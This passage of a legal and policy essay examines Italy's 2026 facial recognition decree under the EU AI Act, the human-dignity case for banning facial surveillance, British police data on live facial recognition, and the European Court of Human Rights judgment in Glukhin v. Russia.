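|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Live | Live | Retrospective |
| Purpose | Preventing threats; finding missing people and victims | Finding suspects and fugitives; finding victims in a criminal case | Identifying suspects after any offence |
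| Who authorises | Prosecutor | Judge | Nobody outside the police |
| Time limit | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable | Data kept for 7 days |
| Urgent cases | Request within 24 hours, decision within another 24 | Judge's confirmation within 72 hours at most | No separate rule |

Under Article 8 of the draft, a provincial police chief or another senior commander would ask a prosecutor for permission, naming the purpose, the area, the people sought and the database. The prosecutor could renew the permission for fifteen days at a time, and the draft set no limit on the number of renewals. In urgent cases, police could begin after telling the prosecutor, even orally.

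Franco Padella, writing for the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, a political research centre, argues in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (2026) that the urgent procedure makes judicial control practically impossible when it is most needed. He contrasts it with the AI Act's requirement of prior authorisation. This is only partly right, because the Act also lets police start first in an emergency and request authorisation within 24 hours, and the draft kept to that deadline. The stronger objection is that, under the draft, police would request authorisation from a prosecutor.

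Under the more unusual Article 10, cameras at places and events with public order concerns, such as football matches, would extract biometric data from the face of everyone who came in. The system would store that data with each person's name and seat number, taken from their ticket. Police could activate facial recognition only after an offence, to identify people whom video or photographs and other verifiable facts already linked to it. Organisers could install the cameras and lend them to the police free of charge.

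This resembles the retrospective half of the Commission's concert example, except that the Commission's cameras only film the audience, while the system in the Italian draft would prepare a searchable database of the whole audience before anyone had committed a crime. The draft came close to violating the ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of CCTV footage, although Italy could have argued that recording people at a gate isn't "scraping".

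Padella (2026), in *AI Act all’italiana*, also singled out these event databases and warned that exceptions, ambiguities and weak controls could make the European safeguards ineffective.

### The Commission's warning and the final decree

On 30 July 2026 the Commission publicly warned Italy that using AI to monitor citizens would break the Act. Magenta (2026), in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, reported the warning and the three purposes for which the Act allows live identification. The draft already followed those purposes closely, so the main problem was more likely the event databases, which the government later changed.

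The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August, after a dispute that had also divided the governing parties, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). It became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, appeared in the official gazette on 15 September and took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026).

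The government kept the overall structure and added safeguards. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) lists checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, a ban on permanent biometric archives, and a stronger role for the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Police may compare faces only with a database built for the particular search and must delete it when the authorisation expires, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026).

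The event databases survived in some form. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the published decree, describes a system that can link images of faces to ticket data and deletes everything automatically after seven days. The word "images" may be the important change, because if the cameras now store pictures and software turns them into biometric data only after an offence, the decree matches the Commission's concert example much better. This makes little practical difference to the audience, since software can quickly process stored pictures of a whole stadium and the names are already attached.

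Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, defended the decree by saying that it left "nothing automatic" to AI and that prosecutors and judges would divide control over police use between them. Il Post noted that he did not explain how.

That omission matters because the press accounts conflict. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) also announced a double check by prosecutor and judge, which suggests that a judge now reviews every live search. But Il Post, citing Il Sole 24 Ore, reported that a prosecutor decides whether to activate the software, as in the draft. The "double check" may simply describe the division already in the draft, which made prosecutors responsible for prevention and judges for criminal investigations. NT+ Diritto and Studio Cataldi both refer to authorisation by the "judicial authority", which in Italy can mean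 a prosecutor or a judge. The judge's role is set out in the new Article 359-ter of the criminal procedure code, which Zazoom's *Il volto nel mirino dell'algoritmo* (2026) describes as governing facial recognition in investigations.

### Can a prosecutor authorise a live search?

Article 5(3) of the AI Act requires authorisation from "a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority". Read literally, this gives Italy a decent argument that its prosecutors qualify, since they belong to the judiciary and don't take orders from the government. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted prosecutors as judicial authorities in European arrest warrant cases if they are independent of the executive.

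In *HK v Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), an Estonian case decided in March 2021, the Court held that a prosecutor's office cannot authorise investigators to obtain a suspect's telephone records if it directs the investigation and may later bring the case to trial. Whoever reviews the request must be neutral between the investigators and the person under investigation, so it is not enough for the office to be independent of the government. The European Commission's draft Guidelines say that similar considerations "may apply" to live identification, and mention prosecutors who supervise the police work in question.

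Italy's best reply is that Article 8 concerns prevention. If nobody has committed a crime, there may be no investigation for the prosecutor to direct and no defendant to oppose. The draft also applied an existing rule on preventive wiretaps, under which police may use what they learn as a lead but not as evidence at trial. But that rule also keeps the results out of the case file, so a person whom police located this way might never find out and could not challenge the search.

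The reply fails for some of the searches that Article 8 covers. When police look for a kidnapping victim, someone has already committed a crime, and a prosecutor will normally be investigating it. Under the draft, police would need a judge to approve a live search for a trafficking or kidnapping victim within criminal proceedings (Article 359-ter), but a prosecutor could approve the same search under Article 8. Terrorism raises a similar difficulty, because preparing an attack is itself a crime in Italy and the prosecutors who would authorise the search work in the offices that investigate terrorism.

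If the final decree kept this arrangement, the Court of Justice might not accept a prosecutor's authorisation at all. If it did, it would probably do so only where that prosecutor's office had no investigation of its own. Italy could remove the doubt by sending every request to the judge who already decides under Article 359-ter.

### The start of live use

McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported Italy's deployment on 1 October, the day after the decree took effect, and described a flurry of activity over the technology elsewhere in Europe. The decree made live searches possible but did not authorise any particular search. The draft decree left minimum accuracy standards and bias checks to a later ministerial decree.

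The draft would have allowed prosecutors and judges to delay the notice to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, by three months, renewable once. It would also have let police report repeated uses together, although the Act requires them to notify each use. If those rules were kept, the Garante might not learn of a search made in October 2026 until the spring of 2027.

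## Does human dignity justify banning facial surveillance?

Italy's decree treats live facial recognition as acceptable if prosecutors and judges supervise it. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had rejected that idea five years earlier, on 18 June 2021, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), their response to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. They called for a ban on any automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context", including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices and keystrokes. They also called for bans on sorting people by ethnicity, gender, politics, sexual orientation or any other ground of discrimination, and on inferring emotions except for purposes such as health and research.

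The authorities opposed identification in public mainly on grounds of privacy and proportionality. To find a few people, a system processes the data of everyone in a station, and nobody has worked out how to inform all those people properly. People also lose the expectation of anonymity in public, which makes them less free to speak, gather and move about. The authorities thought the Commission's proposed limits would not help. Software can identify thousands of people from stored footage in a few hours, so delaying identification does little to protect protesters, and a private security firm's cameras are as intrusive as police ones. They added that there will almost always be enough suspects at large to justify searching continuously.

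The authorities appealed to dignity twice when discussing prohibited uses. They wrote that intrusive AI should be illegal, especially where it may affect human dignity, and gave the example of large-scale data comparisons that include people who have given police little or no reason to watch them. A camera scanning a crowd fits that description, but they didn't develop the point. In the other, fuller appeal, they said that software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime objectifies that person.

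In a press release, *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI*, the heads of the two bodies argued that remote identification means "the end of anonymity" in public places and may call into question the essence of fundamental rights. Under Article 52 of the Charter, no law may destroy the essence of a right, however good the reason. This argument could support a ban without exceptions, and it doesn't depend on dignity.

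The final Act gave the authorities only part of what they asked for:

| Demand in the Joint Opinion | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Ban recognition in public by anyone | Bans live identification for law enforcement only, with three exceptions |
| Treat retrospective identification the same way | High-risk, not banned |
| Ban large-scale identification online | Bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, but not searching them |
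| Ban categorisation on any ground of discrimination | Bans it for six traits, which do not include sex, age or disability |
| Ban inferring emotions, with narrow exceptions | Bans it at work and in education only |
| Ban predicting crime by profiling people | Bans it only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |

### The dignity argument

Campaigners have relied on dignity more directly. An opinion piece in Euronews, *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), claims that public facial recognition infringes people's "essential dignity", whether police use it live or afterwards. Set out step by step, the argument is:

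1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. A system that scans everyone in a public place turns each body into an identifier that others can search and that its owner cannot leave at home.
3. Using people's bodies in this way, without their agreement or any suspicion against them, treats them as mere objects.
4. Scanning everyone is therefore wrong, even if the system makes no mistakes and nobody suffers any further harm.

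The main attraction of the dignity argument is that it would still apply however much the technology improved. It also reflects the fact that people can't leave their faces at home as they can a phone or a car, a difference that can be overlooked when faces are discussed as "data".

The legal basis for the dignity argument is Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which declares human dignity inviolable. According to the official explanations, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *Article 1*, dignity is both a right in itself and the "real basis" of the other rights, and a state must respect dignity even when restricting another right.

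Germany's constitution opens with almost the same words, and German lawyers have done the most to work out what they mean. The jurist Günter Dürig, drawing on Kant, gave the classic interpretation in the 1950s. Under his "object formula", the state violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity.

The formula can lead to strict results. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* that the law violated the right to life together with human dignity insofar as it affected innocent people on board, no matter how many lives the shot might save.

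Supporters of the dignity argument can compare innocent passers-by to the innocent passengers, since the state uses both to deal with somebody else's crime. But scanning people, unlike killing them, leaves them free to walk on, and German judges have been more cautious about applying the dignity argument to surveillance. In 1969 the same court said that the state may not forcibly catalogue someone's entire personality, because that would treat them like a thing, yet it upheld the household survey it was reviewing. In 2018 it held that automatic number plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver they record, even when there is no match, but it applied a proportionality test instead of treating the checks as automatic violations of dignity.

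The argument's weakest step is from "searchable identifier" to "mere object". A constable who stands at a station with a photograph of a wanted man also compares every face with it, and hardly anyone would say this degrades the passengers. Software adds scale, since it can check thousands of people against thousands of photographs. That may well make scanning wrong, but the reason would then be how much the state can learn about everyone, which is a concern about privacy and power.

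### Which bans rest on dignity?

Recital 28 of the Act gives respect for human dignity as one reason for all the bans in Article 5, along with freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. The more specific reasons vary:

- **Live identification.** Recital 32 refers to private life, a feeling of constant surveillance, freedom of assembly and biased errors. It does not mention dignity.
- **Scraping.** Recital 43 refers to mass surveillance and privacy, and the European Commission adds a right to remain anonymous in its draft Guidelines.
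- **Emotion recognition.** Recital 44 refers to weak science, discrimination and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The Commission adds dignity and freedom of thought.
- **Categorisation.** The Commission says outright that sorting people by traits such as race or sexual orientation violates human dignity.

The Commission, like the data protection authorities, stresses dignity when software is used to judge what someone is like, and privacy when it is used to identify them. This division makes sense. Inferring a man's religion from his face treats him as a specimen of a type, which is close to what Dürig had in mind. Identifying him can put him in danger, but it picks him out as a particular individual rather than treating him as replaceable.

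The dignity argument is strongest against emotion recognition. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups Article 19 and EDRi, argue that emotion recognition offends dignity even apart from its scientific flaws, because it puts people into arbitrary categories based on the most intimate parts of their inner lives. An employee can't correct a machine's classification of her feelings the way she could correct a record of her address. But this argument applies equally to border posts and offices, so it supports a wider ban than the one in the Act.

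### Can an inviolable right have exceptions?

The main objection to the dignity argument is that it leaves no room for the exceptions in Article 5. If live scanning violates dignity, and dignity is inviolable, police may never use it, even to find a kidnapped child. If the exceptions are justified, live scanning does not in itself violate dignity, and the ban must rest on proportionality.

The Act applies a proportionality test to live identification. The draft Guidelines say that the practices in Article 5 violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature", but they also say, citing Recital 33, that live identification is allowed where a substantial public interest outweighs the risks. The two statements can't both be true of live identification. The European Parliament's 2023 position, which banned live identification without exceptions, fitted the dignity argument much better.

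One reply is that only *indiscriminate* scanning violates dignity. On this view, a permanent system that checks every commuter against a general watchlist is wrong, but a two-hour search for one kidnapper isn't. Yet the software checks every commuter's face in both cases, so defenders of this view have to say that the reason for the search, its length and its area make the difference. A proportionality test weighs these same factors. The reply plausibly explains why the Act requires a "specifically targeted individual", but it is inconsistent with the claim that scanning innocent people is always wrong.

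Another reply treats dignity as a value that adds weight to one side of the balance, so a court would demand a stronger reason for scanning a crowd than for filming it. *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in border and migration control* (2025) suggests how this might work, arguing for a broader conception of human rights to prevent their gradual erosion and protect dignity as the core principle. A single scan may do little damage, but making it impossible to go anywhere in a city unrecognised may do a great deal. This version of the argument is more useful, but it gives up the claim that dignity is "inviolable". It is also hard to reconcile with the Charter's explanations, which treat dignity as protected whatever the balance.

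Critics also object that dignity is too vague to decide cases. Schouppe, in *The Notion of Human Dignity According to the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, acknowledges that lawyers use the concept in many ways but argues that it has an innate core that these uses do not fully capture. Even if he is right, someone still has to decide whether a face scan affects that core. Both sides can also appeal to dignity, since Article 1 of the Charter requires states to protect it as well as respect it, and the kidnapped child has dignity too. The objection is strongest for identifying people in public and weaker for sorting them by race, where most people who invoke dignity agree about what it rules out.

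### What police gain by scanning crowds

The best recent figures come from Britain, where the AI Act does not apply and police routinely scan crowds against watchlists. They give some idea of what EU police forgo under the ban.

London's Metropolitan Police, in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of which concerned violence against women and girls. The force had made more than 1,400 arrests with the technology since it began using it, and had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of those people. The total was above 2,100 when the force won a court challenge to its policy in 2026, according to *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

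From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, that led to about 170 arrests. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* describes two of them. One was a man wanted for rape, and the other was a 36-year-old woman wanted for more than 20 years for missing a court date over an assault. Under the Act, EU police could seek permission to look for the man but probably not the woman. The force credits the cameras with a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. That comparison can't show how much of the fall the cameras caused, because crime might have fallen without them. The arrests are better evidence of a benefit, although police might have caught some of the suspects anyway.

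The systems also produce few false alerts. The London cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 with a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. In Sussex, police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

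A pilot by the British Transport Police went worse. It scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that calls these figures laughable. One false alert is about what we would expect for a crowd of that size at London's error rate. The pilot went worse because it produced no correct alerts, and that depends on the watchlist and on who walks past as well as on the software.

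Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera, that ten of them are on the watchlist and that the system recognises nine of those:

| False alert rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 9 | 92% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 9 | 10% | 100,000 |

At the higher error rate, police would mostly stop the wrong people, and this alone would be a good reason to switch the system off. At the lower rate that reason almost disappears, and the London cameras do better still. But the system scans every passer-by whatever its error rate. Someone who opposes facial surveillance only because it makes mistakes would have no objection to a system that made none.

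Unequal errors remain a problem. Eight of the ten false alerts in the London report involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was a third (an illustrative figure) and errors were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 300 times. Even then, the software may not be the cause. It tends to confuse people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, argues in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. Choices about watchlists and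 locations could have that effect even if the software were perfectly fair.

### Protest and *Glukhin v. Russia*

The security figures also leave out people who stay away because of the cameras. The European Court of Human Rights considered these people in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez describe in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* as the first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights.

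On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the ride on Telegram, identified Glukhin within two days and arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not announcing his demonstration in advance. Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then to find him in real time, because the government offered no other explanation.

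The Court quoted a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which found that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear being identified. It also quoted a report on Russia, according to which arrests long after a protest intimidate potential participants. Police there could bring a case up to a year later, so protesters had to wait that long to know whether they were safe. This supports the data protection authorities' view that retrospective identification can deter people as much as live identification.

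Neither report measures how many people stay at home, which is hard to do because there is no record of people who decide not to protest. Budapest Pride in 2025 seems to be evidence against a deterrent effect, since the threat of facial recognition did not keep the crowds away. But that march had become a famous act of defiance, and AlgorithmWatch, in *Face recognition as a Trojan horse*, credits protests from across Europe with preventing the prosecutions. Someone thinking of joining a small local demonstration can't count on that kind of support. The deterrent effect is plausible and well supported by testimony, but its size is unknown.

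The Court found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. It called the technology highly intrusive and said that live use needs the highest level of justification. Russia lacked that justification because the offence was minor, the protest was peaceful and nobody had been in danger.

The Court based this on necessity, not dignity. It came closest to the dignity argument when it described a person's image as one of the chief attributes of their personality and said people have a right to control its use. But it treated that right as part of private life, which a state may limit for good reasons. It also declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general, and accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern identification techniques. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin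 v. Russia*, sums up the Court's position as finding the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights.

The judgment goes further than the AI Act's ban in one respect. Police identified Glukhin from the Telegram pictures after the fact, which Article 5 does not forbid, but the Court held that this violated his rights too. The European Convention on Human Rights binds all EU countries, so a Hungarian marcher whom police identified from a photograph the next morning would have a strong case in Strasbourg.
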